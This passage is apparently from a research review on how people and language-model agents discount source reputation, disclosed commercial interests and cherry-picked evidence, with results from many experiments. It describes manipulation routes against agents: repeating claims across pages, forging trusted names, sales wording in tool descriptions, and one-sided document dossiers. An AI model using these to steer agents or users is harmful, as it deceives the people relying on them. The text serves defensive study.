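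Differences between the tasks could explain this. Guan's models judged one person's claim at a time, on the same subject as the log, and could reason briefly before giving a number. Zhang and colleagues' models had to choose between two conflicting reports, and each source's record held eight earlier reports instead of twenty forecasts. A developer who tests a label in one format therefore can't assume that the model will use it in another.

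Guan's study also shows that models apply a source's track record only to some subjects. The villagers also explained local events, such as a recurring summer fever. Five of the six models gave the better forecaster more credit for natural explanations, such as nearby goat pens, but almost no extra credit for spiritual ones, such as the spirits of a burial ground. Some limit is sensible, since skill at forecasting rivers is little evidence of knowledge about spirits. A single score for a whole website is too broad, because it covers subjects on which the site may never have been tested.

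### Familiar names and repeated claims

A label also competes with what a model already associates with a source. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, the largest about the size of GPT-4.1 mini. For each of 3,855 news events, a model chose among three articles, one each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names between the articles, the choices shifted noticeably towards the articles that now carried the favoured names. Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect, and sometimes increased their preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets.

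In a survey of 299 American users of language models by Ashkinaze and colleagues, most agreed that a model should change its answer more for a more reliable source, so a preference for certain sources isn't a fault in itself. But instructions may not override a preference that is wrong or irrelevant. They can work better when they name something to look for. In a shopping task, telling GPT-4.1 nano to prioritise price raised how often it chose the cheapest offer from 48% to 70%. "Prefer sites with a score above 60" may therefore work better than "ignore the outlet's reputation", although Khan and colleagues did not compare the two.

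Wording also affected how the models ranked sources. Their rankings changed when the prompt gave an outlet's age in years instead of its founding date, though the information was the same. GPT-4.1 nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons when it saw the full name, but in only 53% when it saw the service's handle on X. If names influence models this much, a forger can make a source seem more reliable by imitating a trusted name. A label is safer if software assigns it from the web address than if the model infers it from the text of the page.

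Attributing a statement to an unnamed speaker also affects models. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models a sentence that made a conclusion more or less likely, introduced either as something they had learned or with "Someone said that". Jhang tested 15 combinations of model and settings, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The new information moved the models' probabilities in the right direction by 16 to 29 percentage points on average, and the hearsay wording reduced this movement by 2 to 9 points in 13 of the 15 combinations. Nobody knows how far the probabilities should have moved, so Jhang doesn't claim to know whether the reduction was the right size. In several of the models, though, the hearsay wording also led to more movements in the wrong direction, which doubt about an anonymous speaker would not justify.

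In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters two tables that disagreed about an invented person, place or product. The sources were also invented, so the models could not know their reputations. Most models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and both over private individuals and social media users. Repetition can overturn this preference for better sources.

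The researchers then tested three arrangements in which a government agency contradicted social media users. The table shows how far each one moved the models' answers compared with a single user contradicting the agency.

| How the social media version appeared | Average shift in probability |
|---|---|
| Two tables from two different users | 34 points |
| One table that named both users | 6 points |
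| The same user's table, printed twice | 30 points |

Two independent sources deserve more weight than one because their weights in Bayes' rule add up. Suppose there are two possible answers, each user is right 60% of the time, and the agency is right 90% of the time. Each user then has a weight of 0.41 and the agency 2.20, so six users would have to agree to outweigh the agency. A second copy from the same user adds no weight. The models, however, responded strongly to the copy and weakly to a second user. Every model came to prefer the social media version, whether it was given two users' tables or one user's table printed twice.

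A publisher with a poor rating could therefore gain influence over an agent by putting the same claim on several pages. Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess the credibility of the sources and ignore repetition. That reduced the effect but usually did not restore the original order of preference. They measured the probability of an answer given without prior reasoning, so models that reason first might do better.

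### Training models to use source labels

Schuster and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B to resist being swayed by repetition. They used 1,500 pairs of conflicting tables attributed to newspapers and private individuals. The training rewarded the model for giving the same answer when a table was repeated as the original model gave without the repetition. They tested it on tables attributed to government agencies and social media users, which had not appeared in training, and added an instruction to consider the sources' credibility.

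When an agency contradicted an unattributed table, the effect of repeating the table fell from 45.9 points to 9.6, and the model's preference for the agency fell from 29.6 to 21.5. When the agency contradicted a social media user, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2, but the preference for the agency rose from 3.4 to 9.1.

The improvement carried over to new kinds of source, which is more than the instruction alone achieved. But the training taught the model to keep its existing preferences, so a model that wrongly favoured some source would learn to favour it more consistently. The training also did not teach the model what a reliability score means. Other training addresses how models weigh sources. Schuster and colleagues cite 2024 work in which Pan and colleagues trained models to take account of credibility information as they write. Guan cites a 2026 method called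 Epistemic Context Learning, which lets models adjust their trust in other agents based on past interactions.

A developer can also have software apply the label instead of relying on the model to do it. Dropping every page whose source does no better than chance gives those pages a weight of zero, which is closer to the ideal than any of the shifts the two small models showed for such sources. However, the agent then loses whatever those sites get right, and the filter doesn't cover sites that nobody has rated.

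## Disclosing a source's interest or slant

A source can mislead because it does not know the truth or because it gains when readers believe something else. Psychologists call these problems of competence and motive, and they require different adjustments. An incompetent source can err in any direction, so all its claims deserve less weight, whereas an interested source errs in the direction that benefits it. Suppose AI Policy Watch belonged to a firm that sells compliance software. The firm would profit if readers overestimated the penalty under the Agent Accountability Act, so the site's figure of $8.7 million would deserve suspicion. If the site said the penalty was small, that claim would be more convincing than usual because it would go against the firm's interest.

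### How much a motive should matter

Oktar and colleagues, in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*, set out a model of how a rational listener would treat advice from someone with a stake in it. The speaker weighs two rewards:

joint reward = λR_L + (1 − λ)R_S

R_L is what the listener gains by following the advice, and R_S is what the speaker gains. The weight λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for someone who considers only their own reward to 1 for someone who considers only the listener's. The speaker is more likely to give advice that has a higher joint reward. The listener judges whether the advice is good by comparing how likely this speaker would be to give it if it were good and if it were bad.

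In an invented example, a speaker recommends one of two credit cards. One is better for the listener, who has no idea which. The speaker may earn a bonus that is worth as much to them as the better card is to the listener. The table gives the probability that the recommended card is the better one for the listener, assuming the speaker's choices are moderately noisy (the probability of choosing each option is proportional to e raised to four times its joint reward).

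| Speaker | No bonus | Bonus for this card |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly selfish (λ = 0.25) | 73% | 53% |
| Mostly benevolent (λ = 0.75) | 95% | 89% |

With the bonus, the selfish speaker would recommend the card 98% of the time if it were better and 88% of the time if it were worse, so the recommendation is almost no evidence that the card is better. The benevolent speaker would recommend the worse card only 12% of the time.

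When people judge advice in short stories, they follow this pattern closely. Oktar and colleagues asked 626 Americans to judge a credit card, a house or a medicine based on advice from someone such as a stranger or a close friend. In the credit card story, the adviser's referral bonus ranged from nothing to $1,000. Average judgements correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94 to 0.99. People do not treat every incentive as a reason for doubt. In a second experiment, incentives increased trust when the speaker and the listener shared the reward, as the model predicts.

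But a correlation shows only that people discounted advice more when more discounting was warranted. If someone made only half of each warranted adjustment, their judgments would still correlate perfectly with the model's predictions. Each participant also judged 16 combinations of adviser and incentive in a row, which drew attention to the facts that mattered.

### Disclosed conflicts of interest

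People seem to adjust too little for a source's conflict of interest, even when they know about it. In experiments reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), estimators generally discounted advice from conflicted advisers less than they should have, even when the conflict was disclosed. Disclosure also made the advisers exaggerate more. They felt freer to exaggerate once the estimators had been warned, and they had a strategic reason to offset the discount they expected.

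Cain and colleagues warn that these two effects together can leave the reader worse off. Suppose an adviser inflates an estimate by $4 when the conflict of interest is undisclosed and by $8 after disclosing it. An estimator who subtracts $3 because of the disclosure ends up $5 too high, compared with $4 too high without it.

This exaggeration occurs only when the adviser knows about the disclosure. If a developer privately added a note about a publisher to an agent's context, the publisher would have no reason to exaggerate in response, at least until such notes became common enough for publishers to write with them in mind.

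Later experiments on disclosure have had mixed results. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, note that some found perverse effects, while others suggest that feedback, sanctions and social norms reduce them. Cain and Banker doubt that the favourable results apply outside the laboratory, because disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. An ordinary disclosure reveals only that the adviser has a reason to lie or may be biased without realising it.

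In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy studied advisers who had a reputation to protect and who informed clients about the value of jars of coins. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make a conflict of interest worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Competition does little to protect an AI agent from a page forged for a single deception, because the forger has no reputation to lose.

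### Warnings about a biased assistant

In March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues published *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* in *Science Advances*. Participants wrote about subjects including the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. As they wrote, an AI model suggested text that favoured one side, and their attitudes moved towards that side.

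Some participants learned about the bias before writing and others afterwards. Co-author Mor Naaman told Scientific American that neither warning reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci said in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* that this surprised the team, because both kinds of warning had protected people in earlier research on misinformation.

One possible reason is that the participants saw nothing to correct. Requarth (2026) reports in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* that most described the suggestions as reasonable and balanced. A suggested phrase becomes part of the writer's own argument, unlike a false headline, which makes a claim that a reader can reject.

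Even a complete disclosure can fail. Requarth describes a 1997 experiment by B.J. Fogg and Clifford Nass in which a computer praised people for their play in a guessing game. The experimenters repeatedly told some players that the praise had nothing to do with how they had played. These players still rated their own performance higher than players who got neutral feedback rated theirs. They didn't have to estimate how biased the praise was, because they already knew it carried no information.

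*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested disclosure in a shopping task. Each of the 2,012 participants chose an e-book from a large catalogue to receive. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Some participants used a search page, and others used a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

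| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that promoted sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot that promoted them subtly, with no disclosure | 40.7% |

About 20% of people would have chosen a sponsored book by chance. The warning and labels therefore removed only about a seventh of the chatbot's influence, and the data are compatible with anything from no effect to a fall of about 12 points. Open persuasion with full disclosure also worked better than subtle persuasion with no disclosure, so the strength of the sales pitch mattered more than whether people knew about it.

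Many participants apparently hadn't taken in the labels. After choosing a book, they could keep it or exchange it for a dollar. When the researchers later revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points, whether or not they had seen labels from the start. The researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so these were no worse than the others, but the chatbot had harmed buyers by steering them away from their own preferences.

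### How models judge a source's motives

Wu, Liu, Oktar and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested language models against the joint-reward model. They began with a game in which one player could revise a guess after seeing another player's number. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved their guesses further towards a number they had secretly observed than towards one the other player had offered as advice, and further when the players' rewards were cooperative rather than competitive. So both models, to some extent, discounted advice that might have been given for selfish reasons.

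The researchers then gave ten models the stories about credit cards, houses and medicines. Each model rated the speaker's trustworthiness, the attractiveness of the incentive and the quality of the recommended option. Wu and colleagues used the trustworthiness and incentive ratings to calculate how a rational listener would rate the option, and compared the result with the model's own quality rating. The correlation between the two was 0.79 to 0.91 for four leading models that do not reason before answering, about 0.7 for the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini, and 0.29 to 0.61 for three small open models.

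DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, had an average correlation of only 0.33. The correlation was 0.79 when the speaker advised the model itself but −0.14 when the model was helping a user who had received the advice. The model failed in the role that matters more, since an agent normally works on a user's behalf.

The models did much worse on real advertisements. Wu and colleagues took 300 random sponsorship segments from YouTube, removed the brand names, and asked three leading models for the same three ratings. The correlations ranged from −0.01 to 0.19. The researchers then added a sentence to the prompt in which they told the models to consider why the channel was recommending the product and to pay attention to its intentions and incentives. All 12 combinations of model and prompt improved, eight significantly. The average correlation rose from 0.06 to 0.18. The highest was 0.31, which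 means the rational prediction accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in that model's ratings of the products.

This comparison exaggerates the contrast with the stories. Every channel had a sponsor, so the incentives probably varied less than the stories' bonuses, which ranged from nothing to $1,000, and less variation would weaken the correlation even for a careful reader. A transcript also contains information about the product, which a sensible reader would use but the joint-reward model leaves out. Longer transcripts lowered the correlations further. The correlations measure whether a model's ratings are consistent with one another, not whether it judged the products correctly.

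All these models date from 2024 and 2025. Tests of newer ones have measured what agents choose when a listing is openly an advertisement.

### "Sponsored" tags on products and tools

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed shopping agents pages of eight products. They varied the order, prices and ratings at random and attached tags such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" to random products. For a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time, a "Sponsored" tag lowered that share to 8.9% in Claude Sonnet 4, 8.0% in GPT-4.1 and 7.9% in Gemini 2.5 Flash. An "Overall Pick" tag raised it to 24.3%, 19.9% and 42.6% respectively.

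Advertisers usually pay for a better position, and the agents' distrust of the "Sponsored" tag did not offset the benefit of that position. Allouah and colleagues' estimates imply that moving a product from the bottom row to the top, with the tag, would raise its share from 10% to about 25% in Claude, 20% in GPT-4.1 and 11% in Gemini. A rational agent would instead ignore the position, because the tag explains why the product is at the top, and would barely penalize the tag, which is little reason to think worse of the product's price or ratings.

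Agents that choose software tools respond more strongly. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, offered five models two descriptions of the same tool, one neutral and one full of sales language. Wang then added either a "Sponsored" label to the sales version or a warning to the system prompt that some tools were commercial partners. The table shows roughly how often the models chose the sales version, calculated from Wang's figures for three consumer applications.

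| Model | No disclosure | "Sponsored" label | General warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98% | 95% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 99% | 65% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 100% | 74% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 85% | 58% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 34% | 51% |

Both descriptions were of the same tool, so an agent uninfluenced by the sales language would choose each about half the time. With the label, four models still favoured the advertised version, while Claude chose it less than half the time. The general warning affected only Claude. Because the warning did not identify which description was the advertisement, the other models would have had to recognise sales language as a sign of a commercial interest.

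The label also had a much larger effect here than in the shopping test, even after allowing for the different starting points. It lowered the log-odds of a choice by more than 1 in the four models that responded to it, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for the shopping agents. This may be because Wang's agents had only descriptions to go on, while the shopping agents could compare prices, ratings and reviews.

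Wang's label results are exploratory and come from applications where earlier runs had shown large effects. Several of the label effects, including the one for Claude, become uncertain after accounting for differences between applications. How an agent treats sponsored listings also depends on whom its system prompt says it serves, according to a 2026 paper by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma that Wang cites.

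### A disclosed commission

*TourMart* (Liu, 2026) simulated a travel agency that earns different commissions on different packages. One model, instructed to maximise commission, wrote sales messages. A bare template, used as the alternative to these messages, stated the package, the total price, the commission rate and any extras. A second model, acting as the traveller, scored each offer for fit, trust, risk and urgency. A fixed formula then combined these scores with the package's value to determine whether the offer was accepted.

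Llama-3.1-8B accepted every offer written in the template, but only under extreme settings. Liu had to multiply the influence of the scores by at least five and raise the limit on how much they could change an offer's value to at least 10% of the traveller's budget, twice the normal limit. The sample also made this result easy to reach, because every offer in it fell short of acceptance by at most 10% of the budget, so raising its value by that amount was enough.

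On a scale from −1 to 1, Llama gave the template offers average scores of 0.60 for fit and 0.82 for trust, and Qwen2.5-14B gave them 0.01 and 0.87. Both models therefore gave high trust scores to a message that stated the agency's commission. Stating the rate may have made the message seem more honest, but Liu did not test a template without it, so the effect of the commission line alone is unknown.

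At the normal settings, the sales messages had a higher acceptance rate than the template, by 7.7 percentage points in Qwen and 3.5 in Llama, though in the main test Llama's difference could be due to chance. The template disclosed the commission and left out the sales talk, so either change could explain the gap.

### What a disclosure leaves the reader to work out

To use a disclosed interest, a reader has to estimate how likely the source would be to make the same claim if the claim were false. The reader can tell from the disclosure that this probability is higher than it looks, but not how much higher. In *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*, Don Moore, one of Cain's co-authors, says that someone who learns of a doctor's outside ties can guess that they influence the doctor, but not how much. In the credit card example, the bonus should lower a reader's belief by 20 points if the speaker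 is selfish but by only 6 if the speaker is benevolent, so a reader who knows about the bonus but not the speaker's character can't tell which adjustment to make.

The reader also has to set aside an argument they have already read. The shoppers in Salvi and colleagues' study mostly failed to do so, and Robinson and colleagues found the same problem in models that chose code changes after reading an adviser's argument.

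Wang also tested removing the interested party's words altogether, which avoids that difficulty. GPT-5.4 nano chose the adequate tool in 49% of trials when praise accompanied a tool whose capacity was too small for the job, and in 88% when the same limits appeared as plain data fields without any sales text.

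## Disclosing that the evidence was selected

A misleading selection of evidence may contain no false claims for a reader to correct. When a drug manufacturer forwards only its three favourable trials, all three may be accurate, well designed and published in good journals, in which case checking them will only confirm them. The reader goes wrong in drawing a conclusion from the three together, and would need the documents the manufacturer didn't send to discover the mistake.

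Measures such as d′ are of little help here, because a selected set may contain no false items. The reader should accept all three trial results but be less confident in the drug than those results would normally justify. A warning that makes the reader doubt each trial has the wrong effect.

### What five favourable reports are worth

Suppose that each report on a claim favours it with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. One favourable report multiplies the odds on the claim by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Five favourable reports drawn at random multiply the odds by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, which raises a reader's confidence in the claim from 50% to 88%.

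Suppose that an advocate of the claim has ten reports and shows five favourable ones whenever it can. The reader sees the same five documents but learns only that at least five of the ten were favourable. The probability of that is 0.834 if the claim is true and 0.367 if it is false, so the odds rise by a factor of 0.834/0.367 = 2.3. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of reports.

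| Reports the advocate has | Chance of at least five favourable, claim true | Chance of at least five favourable, claim false | Factor | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.078 | 0.010 | 7.6 | 88% |
| 6 | 0.233 | 0.041 | 5.7 | 85% |
| 10 | 0.834 | 0.367 | 2.3 | 69% |
| 20 | 1.000 | 0.949 | 1.05 | 51% |
| 50 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 50% |

The advocate with fifty reports to choose from can almost always find five favourable ones, whether or not the claim is true, so those five deserve no weight.

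The factor also depends on the rule the selector uses. In the next table, the pool is always ten reports and the reader always sees five favourable ones. Only the selection rule changes.

| Rule | Factor |
|---|---|
| Someone picks five at random | 7.6 |
| An advocate shows five favourable reports whenever it can | 2.3 |
| An advocate shows every favourable report and hides the rest | 1 |
| An opponent shows five reports, using favourable ones only when it runs out of unfavourable ones | 58 |

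If the advocate shows every favourable report, the five hidden ones must be unfavourable and cancel out the five shown. If an opponent shows five favourable reports, it had no unfavourable ones to show, so all ten support the claim. Favourable reports can even count against a claim. If an advocate that would have shown five shows only four, the other six must be unfavourable, and a reader's belief in the claim should fall from 50% to 31%.

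A disclosure that only calls the evidence "curated" is compatible with any of these factors. "A lobby group picked these ten articles out of two hundred" is much more useful because it gives the direction of the selection and the size of the pool. With the probabilities above, a lobby group could find ten favourable articles among two hundred whatever the truth, so the reader should give the ten no weight.

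A reader who doesn't know the selection rule can still average over the possibilities, and even a slight suspicion of selection should greatly weaken the evidence. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 90% chance that the five reports are a random draw and a 10% chance that an advocate picked them from fifty. The probability of seeing five favourable reports is then 0.9 × 0.078 + 0.1 = 0.170 if the claim is true and 0.9 × 0.010 + 0.1 = 0.109 if it is false, so the reports favour the claim by a factor of only 1.6, down from 7.6. Five out of five is rare in a random draw, even for a true claim, but almost certain when an advocate has fifty reports to choose from, so this reader should now raise the chance of selection from 10% to about 72%.

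*Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes a reader who makes no such correction and averages whatever is shown. This reader behaves exactly like a Bayesian who believes that the choice of what to show is unrelated to the truth. It may weigh every visible document carefully, with that assumption as its only mistake.

### People who know that evidence is missing

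People make this mistake even when they know they have heard only one side. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave students summaries of six legal disputes. Some students, the "jurors", read both sides' arguments and voted. Others read only the plaintiff's or only the defendant's arguments and predicted how many of 20 jurors had sided with the plaintiff. Their instructions stated repeatedly that the jurors had read both sides. The missing arguments were also easy to guess, because neither side introduced facts beyond the background everyone had read.

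Students who had read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, and those who had read only the defendant's predicted 9.5. When actors delivered longer arguments on video, the averages were 12.6 and 7.7. Students who got only one side were slightly more confident than those who got both. They gave narrower ranges for the number of votes, but their predictions were no more accurate, and in some conditions less accurate. A one-sided case is more coherent than a dispute, and people seem to treat coherence as a reason to be confident.

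Asking students about the missing arguments removed much of the bias. In the last experiment, half the students rated whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read before making their predictions. The gap between the plaintiff-only and defendant-only predictions was 2.7 votes in this group and 7.1 in the rest. On average, the students expected the missing arguments to be only slightly weaker. Brenner and colleagues concluded that the bias came mainly from failing to think about the other side, and less from underestimating it.

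Advertisers can exploit the same failure without saying anything false. If a fund has an even chance of beating the market each year by luck alone, it has a 1 in 32 chance of doing so five years running. A company with 40 such funds, whose results are independent, has a 72% chance of owning at least one with that record. *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements* (Koehler and Mercer, 2009) found that companies do advertise their better funds, with a median performance rank between the 79th and 100th percentile. Both novice investors and financial professionals treated the advertised results as typical unless the advertisement made the selection obvious. In another experiment, with a large, well-known company, a simple cue about the pool of funds corrected the error.

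*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) examined why people ignore what they haven't seen. A computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants were paid for estimating their average accurately. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as their guess, adding others only if there were fewer than three. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

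In one round, most participants saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. Two more numbers were hidden, and both had to be below 100. Such numbers average 70, so the best estimate was 110. A control group that saw "70" in place of each hidden number gave an average estimate of 110, while participants who had to work out the hidden numbers for themselves gave an average of 119.

That average combines two kinds of response. Among participants who followed a consistent method, 87% either corrected fully for the hidden numbers or ignored them completely. Almost 80% of participants gave the right answer when Enke asked for the average of numbers above or below 100, so inability doesn't explain the neglect. Many also ignored hidden numbers when the computer chose at random which ones to show, so they were not merely confused about selection and apparently didn't think of the hidden numbers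 at all.

Enke measured neglect on a scale from 0 (full correction) to 1 (no correction). A one-line hint to pay attention to the draws the source did not show lowered average neglect from 0.50 to 0.30 and the median from 0.50 to 0.10. Simpler numbers or fewer draws also reduced neglect, by about 0.2 to 0.3, even though the hidden values were no easier to infer. Telling participants the true average after each of several practice rounds did not reduce neglect.

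### Telling people the rule

*Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect* (López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas, 2022) reports the closest human test of a bare disclosure. Each participant had an urn of 100 red and blue balls, of which 10, 40 or 60 were red, with equal probability. In each of ten rounds, a computer drew five balls, putting each one back before the next draw. It always showed the red balls it drew, but showed each blue ball with a probability of only 10%. Participants then guessed how many red balls were in the urn. The three groups, of 62 students each, differed only in what they knew about the selection.

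| What participants knew | Guessed 60 red balls |
|---|---|
| The exact rule | 31.3% |
| That they would see only some of the draws | 53.1% |
| Nothing about hidden draws | 56.6% |

The right share was about 33%. Knowing the selection rule almost eliminated the error, while knowing only that some draws were hidden barely reduced it. The vague disclosure didn't make people more cautious either. All three groups were about equally confident, and their confidence grew over the rounds. Participants in the two less informed groups often saw samples that were almost entirely red, although they knew that no urn was more than 60% red. As the calculation about unanimous reports suggests, they had good reason to suspect that the draws had been selected and to work out roughly how.

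Enke's participants knew the rule as well, yet many of them ignored the hidden numbers. Harder arithmetic probably explains the difference. In the experiment by López-Pérez and colleagues, every hidden ball was blue and there were always five draws, so a participant who saw three red balls could tell that the other two were blue. Enke's participants had to infer an average for the hidden numbers and include it in another average. Correcting for missing reports about the real world is harder still, because the number of hidden reports is usually unknown and they may differ in quality.

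### One-sided evidence and language models

Arithmetic may be less of an obstacle for language models. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), models estimated probabilities from the contents of urns, a coloured chip and another person's report. In nine of ten configurations, they combined the evidence correctly to within rounding. The task did not test selection, but the results suggest that current models could calculate a correction if they knew the rule and thought to apply it.

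An agent that reads arguments instead of numbers is easier to steer. For *MillStone*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) collected arguments by human writers on 107 contentious issues, from gun control to whether golf is a sport, and gave them to nine leading models. Each context held arguments for one side only, a three-to-one mixture, an even mixture or no arguments at all. The arguments changed every model's stance on many issues. But every model that took the full test also had issues on which even one-sided arguments failed to change its stance. With no arguments in the context, the model gave the same answer at least 95% of the time in 38.6% of the combinations of model and issue.

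Even balanced arguments can change what a model does. When given no arguments, Claude Opus 4 declined to take a position on gun control in 83.3% of trials. Anthropic's models refused far less often on such topics when they were given arguments, including an even mixture. Triedman and Shmatikov don't judge how far a model should move, because these issues have no agreed answer. Whoever chooses the arguments an agent sees influences the outcome.

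*Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (Usman, 2026) isolated the effect of selecting evidence and then tested whether disclosing the selection reduced that effect. The model Gemma 4-e4b wrote the evidence, a pool of 100 short posts about remote work. The pool had twenty posts at each of five levels, from strongly in favour of office work to strongly in favour of remote work, and each level contained equal numbers of calm, measured, heated and inflammatory posts. In other experiments, one-sided sets may also differ in tone or quality, which makes it impossible to tell whether the selection or the writing persuaded the model.

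Two small models, Llama 3.2-3B and Gemma 4-e4b, read 50 posts in batches of five, reacted to each, and then chose a company policy: a full return to the office, a hybrid arrangement or remote work by default. Every set of posts included 10 neutral ones. The other 40 all favored the office in one set, all favored remote work in another, and were evenly split in a balanced set. After the balanced and pro-remote sets, Llama chose remote work in 50 out of 50 runs. After the pro-office set, it chose the hybrid arrangement in 34 of 50. Gemma chose the hybrid arrangement in every run.

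The order of the posts had no clear effect. When Llama read the same balanced set with either the pro-office or the pro-remote posts last, its decisions differed by 0.06 on a scale where one step between policies counts as 1 (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.14), compared with 0.68 between the pro-office and pro-remote selections. This result may not extend to other models and tasks. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) found that order did matter when models received scientific evidence one item at a time, and that they overreacted to each item. Overreacting in this way makes an agent easier to mislead by sending it only favourable studies.

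### A warning about the ranker

Usman then gave seven open models, most with 4 to 20 billion parameters, a dossier of 45 documents from the pool. Thirty-five favoured one side and ten were neutral. The models made six related decisions, such as where to hire, whether to expand the office and how to judge performance. Each decision had three options, scored 0 for the most office-centred, 1 for the middle and 2 for the most remote. Steering is the average difference between a model's scores after a pro-remote dossier and after a pro-office one, so it would be 2 if the selection completely determined the decisions.

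In one condition, the model read a warning before the dossier that an untrusted ranking system had selected and ordered the documents and "may have intentionally overrepresented one viewpoint". The warning included instructions to "treat prevalence as unrepresentative" and to assess each claim on its merits.

| Model | Steering, no warning | Steering, warning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 1.02 | 0.84 | 0.18 |
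| Nemotron 3 | 0.83 | 0.84 | −0.02 |
| Granite 4 | 0.82 | 0.86 | −0.04 |
| Apertus | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| LFM2.5 | 0.11 | 0.07 | −0.01 |

(The last column gives Usman's own figures. The one for LFM2.5 does not match the difference between its two averages, probably because its decisions moved in different directions and Usman compared the sizes of the movements.)

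The average reduction in steering was 0.025, about 4% of the average steering of 0.60, and could easily be due to chance (p = .281). All of it came from OLMo 3, since the reductions in the other six models average zero. With only seven models, the test could have missed a modest benefit. A rough 95% confidence interval from the seven results runs from −0.04 to 0.09, and a reduction of 0.09 would remove only about 15% of the steering.

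The result resembles the one from the urns, where telling people that some draws were hidden had hardly any effect. Usman's warning was more informative, because it described the likely selection, and a model could see from the dossier which side had 35 documents and which had none. But the warning didn't give the size of the pool or the selector's rule. It also directed attention to the documents on display, and a reader who assesses 35 arguments for office work on their merits has still seen only one side. The prompts that helped people in the experiments by Enke and by Brenner and colleagues directed attention to what was missing. A comparable warning for an agent might ask it to estimate how strong the other side's arguments would be before it decides, but Usman did not try one.

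Several features of the experiment limit what it can show about agents in general. All the evidence concerned remote work, and a model wrote all the posts. The posts gave opinions, such as the claim that people solve problems better when they are near each other, so no decision was right or wrong. A new argument might reasonably change a model's decision, so the ideal amount of steering isn't necessarily zero. Usman also switched off step-by-step reasoning in six of the seven models and set it to low in the other. Correcting for missing evidence takes some thought, so models that reason at length might make better use of the same warning.

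### Stronger agents and short tests

The full 45-document dossiers did not significantly steer three agents based on OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, in any of 18 combinations of agent and decision. The largest effect was 0.40, for Sol and Luna on how to judge performance, and Sol's confidence interval excluded zero before Usman corrected for the number of tests. Many of the other effects were at or near zero, but this result makes the null findings weaker evidence that the dossiers had no effect. Usman did not give these agents the warning, so the experiment cannot show whether a stronger agent would benefit from it.

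Five documents moved the Codex agents more than 45 did. Sol's decision about performance shifted by 0.70 after five one-sided documents and by 0.40 after the full dossier. A long dossier with no dissenting documents might make the selection obvious, but the difference might also come from the neutral documents, which only the full dossiers contained. Usman's design can't separate these explanations or show whether the resistance comes from the models or from the software around them.

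The five-document sets were part of a test that developers could use before deployment, in which they show an agent two mirrored sets of documents and measure how far its decisions differ. In three open models that Usman had held back for this purpose, these differences correlated at 0.855 with the effects of 45 different posts read in batches. The short test flagged 9 of the 13 combinations of model and decision that the longer exposure moved substantially, with no false alarms. It was less clearly related to the effects of a dossier read all at once (a correlation of 0.631, p = .071), so a developer would need to run it in the format that the agent will actually use.

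### Balancing the evidence or searching again

Developers can also change the evidence instead of describing its flaws. Yang, Dong and colleagues (*Factual Yet One-Sided*, 2026) added accurate but one-sided documents to those that four models retrieved on 210 controversial questions. They scored each answer +1 if it supported the proposition, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral. When the added documents made up an average of 18.9% of the documents on a topic, all four models' answers shifted towards the side the added documents favoured. Smaller shares caused smaller shifts.

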